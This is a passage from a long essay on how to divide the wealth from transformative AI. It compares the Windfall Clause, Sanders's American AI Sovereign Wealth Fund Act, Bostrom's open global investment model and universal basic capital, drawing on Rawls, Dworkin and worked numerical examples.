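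They also find that transformative AI can do more for growth and welfare if laboratories prioritize research and investment over consumption, and that laboratories must pay special attention to safety, which competitive markets would undersupply. Prioritizing investment affects when people receive the gain. If the three people invest 30 of their 90 units and the investment doubles, they have 60 to share now and 60 later. The total rises to 120, but they still need a rule for dividing it.

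A welfare rule can divide the gain of 90 quite differently from a rule of equal shares. The table assumes that each extra unit adds less to a person's welfare than the last, and that the three people get the same welfare from the same holdings unless one is ill.

| Rule for the gain of 90 | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 (+30) | 34 (+30) | 31 (+30) |
| Greatest total welfare | 35 (+25) | 35 (+31) | 35 (+34) |
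| Greatest total welfare, if the outsider needs treatment costing 20 | 28.3 (+18.3) | 28.3 (+24.3) | 48.3 (+47.3) |

The gains in the middle row are equal only because of the assumptions. The outsider's illness changes those assumptions and raises the outsider's gain to more than half the total. The last row assumes that treatment restores the outsider to the same position as the others, with the same amount left to spend. Incentives can also change the result, as in the earlier variant, where a welfare rule prefers gains of 40, 25 and 25 to gains of 20 each. Unlike the Windfall Clause, then, a welfare rule selects shares, but it gives equal division no special standing.

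Pricing for welfare can also hurt people. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, derive prices for AI companies that want to serve society as well as their shareholders. They find that wider access to AI comes with lower profits and risks to workers. A company that cares about total welfare may cut its prices toward the cost of supplying each extra user. But cheap AI may displace low-income workers faster, so Lehr and Restrepo say that a company more worried about the labour market may keep prices higher for a while. Some people who would have used AI then go without it, to protect people whose jobs it threatens. How to weigh the two groups depends on how badly off each would be, and a rule that everyone should gain equally wouldn't help much in deciding that.

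### Does the money come too late?

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. They point out that in the 1970s the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenues of about 0.4% of world output, and the government broke it up. A company with profits of 1% of world output would be far larger, and might be able to overturn, evade or ignore the clause. They would rather spread opportunities early, through wider access to computing power, training and ownership, so that fewer people depend on a donation later. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* similarly argues that by the time people need redistribution, those who control AI may be too powerful to tax.

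Huang and Manning understate what the company would pay. They calculate that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of its profits, but 1.81% is the donation as a share of world output. The donation would be about 18% of the company's profits. This correction weakens their complaint that there would be little to share, but not their complaint about power.

A defender can reply that the clause is designed for this danger. The company commits itself while it is still weak enough for courts to enforce the pledge. Its obligations start small, at 0.1% of world output, so there is time to test the arrangements before large sums are at stake. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest choosing a jurisdiction with reliable courts and giving the distributing body a stake in the company. They think companies would be less willing to accept a scheme that takes effect immediately,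 because an obligation that is certain to arise costs more than one that probably won't.

Huang and Manning also argue from the history of monopolies that governments would probably break up or nationalise such a company before the clause took effect. But governments strong enough to do that could presumably enforce a contract too. If governments were too weak, early measures would have to prevent the company from becoming so powerful, which would be difficult to achieve with training programmes and shared computers.

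The reply is much weaker on control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares profits but not power over AI, and any stake they would give the distributing body would carry no votes. In each row of the table for the 43 units, the developer still runs the system and has more than anyone else. Egalitarians such as Anderson, who care about equal standing rather than equal shares, could object to all three rows for the same reason.

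### What has become of the clause

No major laboratory seems to have adopted the clause by late 2026, although the evidence is thin. Jason, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 forum post proposing a scheme that could start at once, says the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf". The closest precedent at an AI company was OpenAI's decision in 2019 to cap its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with any further profits going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, which is roughly the risk with a promise that becomes more expensive to keep as it becomes more likely to matter.

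Recent offers are for a fixed share of a company's equity and don't depend on a windfall. Anthropic's offer is 5% of its shares. OpenAI might donate 1% to 5% of its equity to a public wealth fund for American citizens, according to OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*.

The Windfall Trust began as a sketch in an appendix and is now a separate project. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* gives its aim as a global, universally accessible safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the description of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, the assets would belong to all of humanity, but a basic income would go to the poorest first, creating a steadily rising income floor.

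This differs from paying everyone the same. Suppose the trust has 15 units to pay out, and the developer holds 10, the worker 4 and the outsider 1. Equal payments of 5 would leave them with 15, 9 and 6. Under a rising floor, the outsider would receive 9 and the worker 6, so that all three had 10. The developer would own a third of the trust's assets but receive nothing from it until the others had caught up.

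## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: an equal payment to everyone in one country

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the US government to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies. Publicity from his office suggests that the income could give everyone in the country an equal payment of more than $1,000 a year, whereas the Windfall Trust would pay the poorest first. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* leaves Congress to decide how to share out the money.

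### What the bill would do

The bill would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company that also does other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. Each AI company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half. If a company had 100 shares, it would issue another 100, and someone who had owned 10% would own 5%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the public fund.

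A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four members could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

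Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, in the Senate on 18 June 2026. It had no listed cosponsors at first, according to Columbia Gorge News, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

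### Who gets the $1,000?

Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value from current share prices and assumes that it pays out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of roughly 340 million people. The arithmetic is correct, but payments of that size would leave nothing for health care, education and housing, which the bill also lists among the purposes of the money. If Congress spent half of the $350 billion on those, the payment would fall to about $515 per person.

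The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. Fortune (2026) describes the money as an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That would be difficult for companies that still spend more than they earn.

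The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, after costs. The money is for "direct payments to the American people" and for ensuring that everyone in the United States has a decent standard of living, "in such manner as Congress may provide". The bill doesn't define the American people or require equal payments. Congress could pay only adults or only citizens, pay more to the poor, or spend all the money on schools. If it excluded 20 million residents, for example, each remaining resident could get about $1,094.

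### From collective knowledge to a public claim

Sanders makes his case for a public share in the findings at the start of the bill. The main argument has four steps:

1. AI gets its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence.
2. So AI is a public resource.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
4. So the public should share in the wealth from AI.

Sanders's argument does not depend on whether people deserve their talents. He comes closest to that subject when his office quotes him denying that AI was "a brilliant idea that just popped into Mark Zuckerberg's head", but there he is talking about what went into AI. Suppose the developer had built the system alone on a desert island, using only mathematics they had worked out themselves. On Sanders's argument, the worker and the outsider would then have no claim to the gain, but someone who objects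 to rewards for undeserved talent would object as much as before.

Sanders also accuses the owners of AI companies of having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. The accusation assumes that writers and musicians have a claim to what they make, even when it comes easily to them because they were born gifted. Nozick would agree. Anyone who thinks that talent gives people no claim to its products would have to explain where a gifted novelist's claim comes from before making the same accusation.

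The weakest step is from 1 to 2. Engineers use mathematics they didn't invent and novelists learn from earlier novels, but few people would call a bridge company or a novel a public resource. If drawing on collective knowledge were enough, the public could claim a share of almost any business. Sanders might answer that AI companies copied actual books and songs, and that their products now compete with the people who made them. This distinguishes AI from bridges, but it is a complaint on behalf of particular authors and musicians, and much of the public has never written a book or a song.

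In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders words the claim more carefully, writing that AI is "being built on a public resource", namely the accumulated knowledge, creativity and labour of mankind. On this version, the knowledge belongs to the public, and the companies owe something for using it. This is a better argument, because the public can have a claim to knowledge without having a claim to everything people make with it. But it also needs an amount that the companies owe, and step 3 doesn't give one, since the public would share in the wealth even if the government took 1%.

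### Why half?

Sanders doesn't derive the 50% figure from the value of collective knowledge. Vincent (2026), who has since 2019 studied ways of paying the public for its data, thinks people could roughly estimate how much of an AI system's value comes from data and how much from computing power, technical progress and other things. In the meantime, Vincent writes, "We just need to pick some number", and 50% might be a reasonable placeholder.

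A uniform rate also fits the argument badly. The bill would take half of a company that makes chips for AI data centres, although training data contributes to its profits only indirectly. It would also take half of an AI developer that had paid for every book it used. Under Vincent's alternative, the government would presume that a set share of the economic rent from a highly capable system came from common data, and companies could reduce their tax by proving otherwise. If a system earned $10 billion in rent and the share was 50%, the company would initially be taxed on $5 billion. If it proved that half of the relevant data came from licensed or similarly acceptable sources, the taxable amount might fall to $2.5 billion.

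Control is a better reason for choosing half. Sanders wants the government to be able to block company decisions that hurt citizens, and half the votes would generally be enough for that. The bill requires half of each class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control by holding a special class with extra votes. But the need for control doesn't explain why the public should also have half the money, since a fund with half the votes and a tenth of the dividends could block the same decisions.

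The two aims can also conflict. The bill allows the fund's directors to put safety and worker welfare ahead of a company's financial interests, and protects them from legal challenge when they do. If they held back a dangerous system, they would be doing what Sanders wants, but they might also reduce everyone's payment.

### Why the same amount each?

Suppose Sanders is right that the fund should take half. In the three-person example, the fund takes 45 of the 90 gained and the developer keeps the other 45, so before any payments the three hold 55, 4 and 1. Suppose also that the worker wrote four times as much of the training text as the outsider, and the developer wrote none. The bill's language suggests at least three ways to pay out the fund's 45.

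| Basis for the payments | Developer | Worker | Outsider | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount for everyone | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Compensation for the text used | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| A decent standard of living, set at 20 | 0 | 16 | 19 | 10 |

The top row fits the $1,000 payment, the middle row fits the accusation of theft, and the bottom row fits the promise of a decent life for every man, woman and child. That promise is sufficientarian, so it does not determine how to divide the remaining 10.

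Equal payments are hard to defend if the public's claim rests on contribution. A newborn has contributed nothing to any training set but would receive as much as someone who had spent thirty years writing software and giving it away. Share Alliance and Capital Economics' *Stock for Data & Creativity* (2026), which also starts from contribution, instead proposes that technology companies issue stock to the people whose data and creativity build them, with more going to the generations most exposed to disruption by AI. The economist Varoufakis (2024) starts from what users and taxpayers contribute, but he would make large technology companies put new shares into a public trust that would pay every citizen the same dividend. Since users and taxpayers contribute very different amounts, he needs some further reason for equal dividends.

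The difficulty of measurement could be such a reason. Vincent advises against basing individual cheques on fine-grained estimates of what each person's data is worth, and prefers coarser spending until better methods exist. This resembles Rabinowicz's argument for treating people equally when an allocator can't tell their claims apart. That argument works reasonably well for the millions of people who have each posted a few thousand comments online. It works less well for newborns or prolific authors, because even a rough measure would show that they differ. Coarse spending could also go to public goods instead of equal cheques, which Vincent and colleagues suggested in 2021 as a good first step for such a tax.

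Common ownership avoids the problem of the newborn. If nobody alive has a special claim to the accumulated knowledge of humanity, then a baby may own as much of it as a professor does. A baby in Kenya may own as much too, and Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* argues that the logic of the Sanders plan applies globally. But people who own something together don't have to split the income from it equally. The residents of a town own its library together, and those who read a lot get more out of it than those who never visit. Common ownership most plausibly gives each person an equal say in how to use the proceeds, which can lead to unequal shares. The bill respects that equal say better by leaving the payments to Congress than it would by fixing them at $1,000.

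### Alaska, Norway and oil

Sanders's main precedents are the public funds that Alaska and Norway built from oil. Alaska's fund, created in 1976, paid each Alaskan $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, by the bill's figures. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

Alaska originally planned to pay longer-term residents more. In 1980, its legislature voted to pay adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Someone who had arrived a year earlier would have got $50, and someone who had been there throughout would have got $1,050. The state defended this partly as a reward for past contributions, but the US Supreme Court held in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) that this was not a legitimate state purpose and struck the plan down. Alaska then paid everyone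 the same. The court's reason concerned how a state may treat newcomers, so it doesn't show that common ownership of a resource requires equal payments.

Norway's fund is much larger and pays no personal dividend. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen. The Norwegian government spends some of the returns through its ordinary budget. Fortune reports that Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education. The Texas fund cited in the bill provided nearly $5 billion for the state's schools for 2026–27. A family with three children at school benefits far more from this spending than a retired couple.

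Sanders's fund would also carry more risk than Norway's. Norway invested its oil money in shares of thousands of companies around the world to depend less on oil, while the AI fund would consist of AI stock. If share prices halved, the payment of $1,029 would fall to about $515, unless the fund began to sell its shares. Sanders's office notes that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose income.

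Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, has a more basic objection to the comparison. He points out, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, that Norway and Alaska used revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The US government doesn't own the books and conversations that AI companies used, many of which belong to somebody else.

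Sanders could reply that governments own oil only because the law gives it to them. In much of the United States, a landowner owns the oil under their own field. A legislature that can make oil public can presumably also create a public claim to payment for the use of collective knowledge. This seems right, but it then matters when the claim is created. Oil companies knew about the state's claim before they drilled in Alaska or the North Sea, so they could decide whether the oil was still worth extracting. People who invested in AI companies before 2026 had no such warning. The reply therefore justifies a charge on future training better than it justifies a claim to half of the existing stock.

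### Other grounds for a public stake

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. In a passage quoted in the bill, the company says citizens with a stake would include people "not invested in financial markets". The concern seems to be that rising share prices do nothing for people who own no shares. That concern gives people without investments a stronger claim than people who already own plenty of AI stock, but OpenAI would include both. Fortune (2026) reports that companies would contribute to the fund voluntarily, so its size would depend on how much they gave.

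In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a larger scheme because he expected AI to shift economic power from labour to capital. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) summarises it: companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and every adult American would receive cash and stock. If the companies issued new shares for this purpose, they would take nearly three decades to dilute their original owners as much as Sanders's plan would at once. Altman's plan leaves out children and Sanders's estimate includes them, but the shift from labour to capital doesn't explain either choice.

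Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and the bill quotes the company's two purposes for them, which are to influence how the industry behaves and to distribute AI wealth "more equitably". *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) also lists an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the industry's own policy proposals. The second purpose implies a direction of change but not a particular division, since many divisions would be more equitable than leaving nearly everything with a few shareholders.

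President Donald Trump has said even less about how to divide the gains. In June 2026 he spoke of a possible "partnership with the American public" and, according to Zuckerman, of "giving back something to the public", which he said would become very rich. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports a public stake but prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. In February 2025, Trump had ordered plans for a national wealth fund to lighten the tax burden on families and small businesses and provide economic security. A fund that cut taxes would benefit people roughly in proportion to the tax they pay, rather than equally.

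In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private wealth. This reason for a public stake could also help to set its size. For example, a data centre needs a grid connection, and some firms have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. If the government could provide one sooner, the value of the years gained would be a natural starting point for negotiating the public's share. A company that took nothing from the state would owe nothing on this ground, even if it had trained its models on other people's books.

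Byrne also has a practical motive. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of people expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected them to be shared fairly. Byrne worries that workers who expect to gain nothing will be slow to adopt AI. To win them over, a government might have to pay them more than people without jobs.

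### Confiscation and investment

Many of the people who would lose half their stake under Sanders's bill are not billionaires. They include employees who took shares instead of higher pay and retired teachers whose pension funds hold technology stocks. The tax looks like confiscation to them because they bought or earned their shares legally, and some will have paid a price that already reflected years of expected growth.

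Sanders would say that the companies took the material first. If a company used work unlawfully, its shareholders can't complain when it has to pay. But the amount should then depend on what the company took, and the money should go to the people it took from, whereas the Act takes a uniform 50% and pays everyone. Sanders has a stronger case if he treats the measure as a tax like any other. Governments often tax people who have done nothing wrong, and nobody has a right to the exact tax rates that applied when they invested. He would then need to justify the measure as people justify other taxes, for example by what the money would do for those who receive it.

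The tax could also discourage investment. A company whose annual AI sales passed $200 million would lose half its stock to the fund, so the founder of a company with $190 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing or to sell the company abroad. The bill contains rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but it could not prevent founders from keeping sales below the threshold.

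The requirement to match later share issues may do more damage. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 after the first tax, with the fund and the existing private owners holding 500 each. It sells new shares for 100 to pay for a project that will add 150 to its value. Without the matching rule, the new investors would hold shares worth 100, and the fund and the existing owners would each have 525. With the rule, the fund must own half of the new total of 1,150, or 575. The new investors hold 100, which leaves the existing owners with 475, a loss of 25 on a project that adds 50 more than it costs. They would break even only if the project added 200, twice its cost.

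Companies could avoid this problem by borrowing or using their own profits, but young AI companies have relied heavily on selling shares. The bill could instead exempt shares sold for cash. Sanders has no need to tax them, because an investor's new money doesn't come from humanity's collective knowledge.

Even a tax that reduces the total gain could leave most people better off than no tax. If a 50% tax reduced the total from 90 to 60, the fund would receive 30 and could pay each of the three people 10, while in an untaxed market the outsider would gain nothing and the worker would lose 3. But if a 40% tax had no effect on the total, the fund would receive 36 and could pay each person 12. A follower of the difference principle would then choose 40%, and would not need the premise about collective knowledge. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason to start below 50% or phase the tax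 in.

Zuckerman reports another economic worry, shared by economists on the left and right, that a government with a deficit can only pay for a wealth fund by borrowing. This worry applies to plans in which the government buys shares. Sanders's fund would receive its shares as tax, although the government could use the same revenue to reduce its debt instead.

### What the poll asked

News outlets reported in July 2026 that seven in ten Americans favoured the transfer. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults. A randomly chosen half, 849 people, read that "a Senator" had proposed a law requiring AI companies to hand over half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Of these, 21% strongly supported the proposal and 48% somewhat supported it. The other 841 read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported it.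 The margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample and about 4 for each half, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports majority support among Democrats (82%), independents (77%) and Republicans (59%) when the question didn't name Sanders. When it did, Republican support was 48%.

The wording probably raised these numbers. Respondents could support or oppose the proposal strongly or somewhat, but the published results list no option for people who weren't sure. Another question in the same survey, about who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, did include that option, and 35% chose it. The question about stock also didn't mention current shareholders or possible effects on investment. It didn't mention payments either, so the poll provides no evidence that Americans want equal payments.

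A majority can favour an unjust policy, particularly when most of its members expect to gain at a minority's expense. Public support does affect whether a law is legitimate and whether it will last. Surveys can also provide some evidence about justice if they examine people's reasons. A survey could ask half its respondents about a company that used books without permission and the other half about one that paid for all its data. If support for taking half the stock were much lower for the second company, people would seem to be relying on something like Sanders's argument. If support were the same for both, they would probably have some other reason, such as a dislike of great fortunes or the prospect of $1,000.

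## Ownership instead of payments: open investment and universal capital

A shareholder in an AI company has a claim on its profits that doesn't depend on Congress or a board of trustees approving a payment. Nick Bostrom, whose common good principle underlies the Windfall Clause, would let anyone in the world buy such shares, while supporters of universal basic capital would give them to everybody.

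### An open market in AI companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines one or more companies developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) under the host government's safety rules. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some classes of share could carry more votes than others. Governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes, which would presumably rule out Sanders's plan to take half the companies' stock.

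Bostrom regards the existing market as a rough version of this model. When he wrote in mid-2025, the public could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still private.

His case is mostly practical. Courts have long experience of protecting shareholders, including foreign ones, and he thinks this makes property law more dependable than a new treaty. The United States ended its wartime nuclear partnership with Britain in 1946 despite written agreements, but its constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. Influential people who owned shares would have a reason to defend the companies against seizure, and rival countries could profit from AI without building it first. AI companies would also resist this model less than they would resist nationalisation. None of these reasons concerns what shareholders are due, and most would hold even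 if only the rich bought shares.

Bostrom compares the fairness of his open investment model with that of a national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.89 for the world's wealth and 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. If the United States nationalised AI development and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake. The comparison probably makes open investment look more equal than it would be, since ownership of a young AI company is usually more concentrated than stock ownership in general.

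The result also depends on how many people the nationalising country contains. If the developer and the worker were fellow citizens and split the gain of 90 equally, the three people would gain 45, 45 and 0, a Gini coefficient of 0.33. If all three bought shares in proportion to their prior holdings, they would gain 60, 24 and 6, a coefficient of 0.40. Open investment would then be more unequal, but the outsider would get 6 instead of nothing.

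Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries could afford few shares and would have very little influence. He calls this inequity "unfortunate" but asks "compared to what?", since they would probably have even less under a national project or a privately held company. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf. This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing among the likely arrangements, but it doesn't establish whether 6 is a fair gain for the outsider.

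Bostrom also considers whether shares will matter much if AI makes humanity extremely rich. If someone who owned 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have 10 solar systems. That would satisfy a sufficientarian. But he notes that some people care about having more than others, and that the prospect of such generosity may not reassure anyone.

### The price of a share

Proportional gains of 60, 24 and 6 require all three people to invest everything they have at the start, when the company is worth only the 15 they put in. The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In every row, the company succeeds and the final total is 105.

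| How people get their shares | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three invest everything at the start | 70 (+60) | 28 (+24) | 7 (+6) |
| Each first sets 1 aside to live on | 77.5 (+67.5) | 26.5 (+22.5) | 1 (+0) |
| The others buy in after the company's value reaches 50 | 95.5 (+85.5) | 7.6 (+3.6) | 1.9 (+0.9) |
| Everyone receives an equal grant | 40 (+30) | 34 (+30) | 31 (+30) |

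In the second row, the outsider has nothing left to invest. In the third, the developer founds the company alone with 10, and the other two can buy new shares only once the company is worth 50. Their 5 units then buy an eleventh of it. Anyone may buy at that price, but the developer still gets about 95% of the gain.

Real valuations have risen much more steeply. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai describes turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The general public was not invited to invest at the earlier valuation. Bostrom suggests designing stock market listings so that ownership is widely spread from the start, but people who buy at the full market price can expect only an ordinary return. To share the windfall with them, the company would have to sell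 them shares for less than their likely value.

### Carrying old inequalities forward

Rawls objects that natural liberty lets arbitrary starting points influence how much people receive, and this objection applies directly to an open share market. If the developer inherited the original 10, buying shares turns a morally arbitrary lead of 9 over the outsider into a lead of 63.

Suppose the developer had saved the 10 by working longer hours. A luck egalitarian could then accept the original gap, and might call the profit good option luck because the developer risked those savings. But the outsider could invest only a tenth as much. If that was because of bad schooling rather than a choice to work less, the difference in their profits is partly brute luck.

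Dworkin thought a market could achieve equality if people entered it on equal terms. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe his test for an auction of a society's resources, which is that nobody would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's. *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, an article on his theory, calls such a distribution a competitive equilibrium "from equal split". If each of the three people entered the share market with 5, each could gain 30. If the worker chose to spend the 5 on travel and the total gain was still 90, the other two would gain 45 each, and the worker could hardly complain. This could be exactly the market that Bostrom describes except for the starting holdings, and an open market doesn't justify those.

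A defender of open investment can reply that the stock market shouldn't be used to correct past injustice. On this view, the government should tax the developer's 10 units if they are unjust, and otherwise the developer may invest them like anyone else. Every unit invested at the same time earns the same return, which is how Heath suspected most people would divide the interest on a joint account. This reply is good if someone does correct the starting points. Equalising the original holdings would take 5 units from the developer, while waiting until the investment has paid off would mean taking 35 from someone with far more power to resist.

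According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Wei Dai's own objection to the windfall is that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of a catastrophe that could destroy humanity. This objection doesn't depend on luck. Bostrom answers that the economy seldom ties rewards to people's effect on that risk, and that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under existing rules. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars, as long as total rates didn't come close to 100%.

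That allows many ways of dividing the gains. For example, if a government taxed gains of 60, 24 and 6 at 50% and shared the revenue equally, the three would gain 45, 27 and 18. Bostrom's presumption protects people who have already invested, but it doesn't determine what tax rate a legislature should announce for the next company.

### Grants of capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) define universal basic capital as a grant of assets, such as shares in AI companies or an index fund, that lets people live off the dividends. They rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control over capital citizens would have. Under a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians. A sovereign wealth fund adds a shareholder's vote, which the state casts for them, and universal basic capital lets them cast it themselves. The proposal that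 gives citizens the most control provides each of them with a switch that can shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike.

People with a basic income could buy shares themselves, so supporters of universal capital need a reason to give out shares instead of cash. Trammell and Ho mention that people might save too little, that concentrated ownership might let the wealthy dominate everyone else, and that a state might be able to manage investments more cheaply. They also raise a doubt about how urgent this is, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Even if the case for shares succeeds, it doesn't require everyone to have the same number, because people could save enough and be protected from domination under many unequal divisions.

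In *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema magazine, proposes to start from the accounts that the US government is already creating for children, each with a public deposit of $1,000. An annual levy on the big technology companies, of perhaps 1% of their market value, would pay for future deposits. The companies could pay the levy in shares, which the state would pass straight to personal accounts. Gardels argues that the public's data is the raw material of AI. Like Sanders's argument, this does little to support giving everyone an equal share.

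Families can add up to $5,000 a year to these accounts. At an assumed return of 7%, a child whose parents added nothing would have about $3,400 after 18 years, while one whose parents added the maximum every year would have about $173,000. The equal deposit would do little to close that gap. Gardels reports in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that a California programme instead deposits up to $1,500 for each low-income first grader in the state's public schools. He also counts this as an early form of universal basic capital, although it leaves out richer children.

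In Noema, Huang and Manning add to their case against redistributing wealth late by arguing that assets can grow and benefit a person's descendants, whereas a monthly payment keeps the recipient dependent on whoever pays it. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. For AI, they suggest a guaranteed allocation of computing power for every citizen, and shares in driverless trucking companies for the drivers those companies replace. The shares would compensate only those drivers, so the outsider would get none.

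### Property-owning democracy

Huang and Manning present predistribution as a practical form of what Rawls called a property-owning democracy, in which businesses are private and laws and taxes keep the ownership of capital widely spread. They overstate his view when they say he considered it superior to every other system he examined. He thought liberal socialism, in which worker-controlled firms compete in a market, could also be just. Understanding Society's *Property owning democracy* (2010) explains that he considered the choice between the two a practical one.

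Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism, which lets a small class own most productive property and uses taxes to support the poor. He thought these owners would control the economy and, indirectly, politics. He also objected that a welfare state mainly helps people after they have lost out, and wanted citizens instead to start with enough capital, education and skill to deal with one another as equals. In *Property-Owning Democracy*, published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Paul Weithman stresses that on Rawls's view institutions also shape how citizens see one another. A welfare state may encourage people to pity the worst off as victims of misfortune, whereas Rawls wanted citizens to regard them as equals to whom they owed reciprocity.

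O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, doubts parts of this argument. A welfare state could protect its politics by paying for election campaigns and restricting corporate donations, and it could do much to secure fair opportunity with good schools and heavy inheritance taxes. He thinks Rawls's best argument comes from the difference principle, which covers authority and the social conditions of self-respect as well as income. In his example, a small elite makes all of a society's investment decisions. Taxes could equalise incomes, but the elite would still decide what jobs other people could have.

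Shares that carry votes could spread this power, depending on how people divide them. Under proportional purchases, the developer would own two thirds of the shares and could outvote the other two people. An equal grant would give each person a third, so any two could outvote the other. But gains of 40, 25 and 25 would also leave the developer without a majority. Rawls asks only that wealth be "evenly enough shared over time" to protect political liberty and opportunity, and several divisions could meet that standard. O'Neill takes the standard to mean broadly equal holdings of capital, which still allows some differences.

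Equal numbers of shares wouldn't guarantee equal influence if companies used the unequal voting rights that Bostrom allows. If three people had 30 shares each, but the developer's shares carried ten votes each and the others' carried one, the developer would cast 300 of the 360 votes.

Wide ownership may also be hard to maintain. O'Neill discusses a proposal by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to give every young adult a one-time grant of $80,000, and observes that capital could still end up in few hands. If the worker and the outsider each sold 20 of their 30 shares to the developer, the developer would own 70 of the 90. A government could forbid such sales, but then an outsider who needed 20 for medical treatment could not raise it. Rawls relied on taxes and inheritance laws to keep spreading ownership. Under such laws, the outsider could sell shares to pay for treatment, and the developer's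 heirs would not inherit all the developer's shares.

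## Dividing the gains between countries

The fund in Sanders's bill might pay out $350 billion a year. Divided equally, that is about $1,029 for each person in the United States, or about $43 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Someone who thinks that talent gives nobody a larger claim could accept either division, because that view doesn't settle which people should share the money.

A third possibility is to divide the gains equally among countries. Each of the 193 members of the United Nations would then get about $1.8 billion, which is roughly $180,000 for each of the 10,000 or so people of Tuvalu, $5 for each American and $1.25 for each Indian.

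### Is birthplace like talent?

Most people who would receive the $1,029 live in the United States because they were born there, and nobody chooses where to be born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many rich people would attribute the difference between themselves and poor people in poor countries to luck, and infer that it is unjust.

The philosopher Charles Beitz developed this thought in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Rawls had imagined representatives of different countries choosing rules for international relations behind a veil of ignorance. Beitz argued that if they didn't know what natural resources their own countries had, they would also agree to share the benefits of those resources, so that a country without oil or good farmland could still support just institutions. He thought resources were a clearer case of moral arbitrariness than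 talents, because a talent is part of a person, who may have some special claim to use it, and nobody is connected to an oil field in that way.

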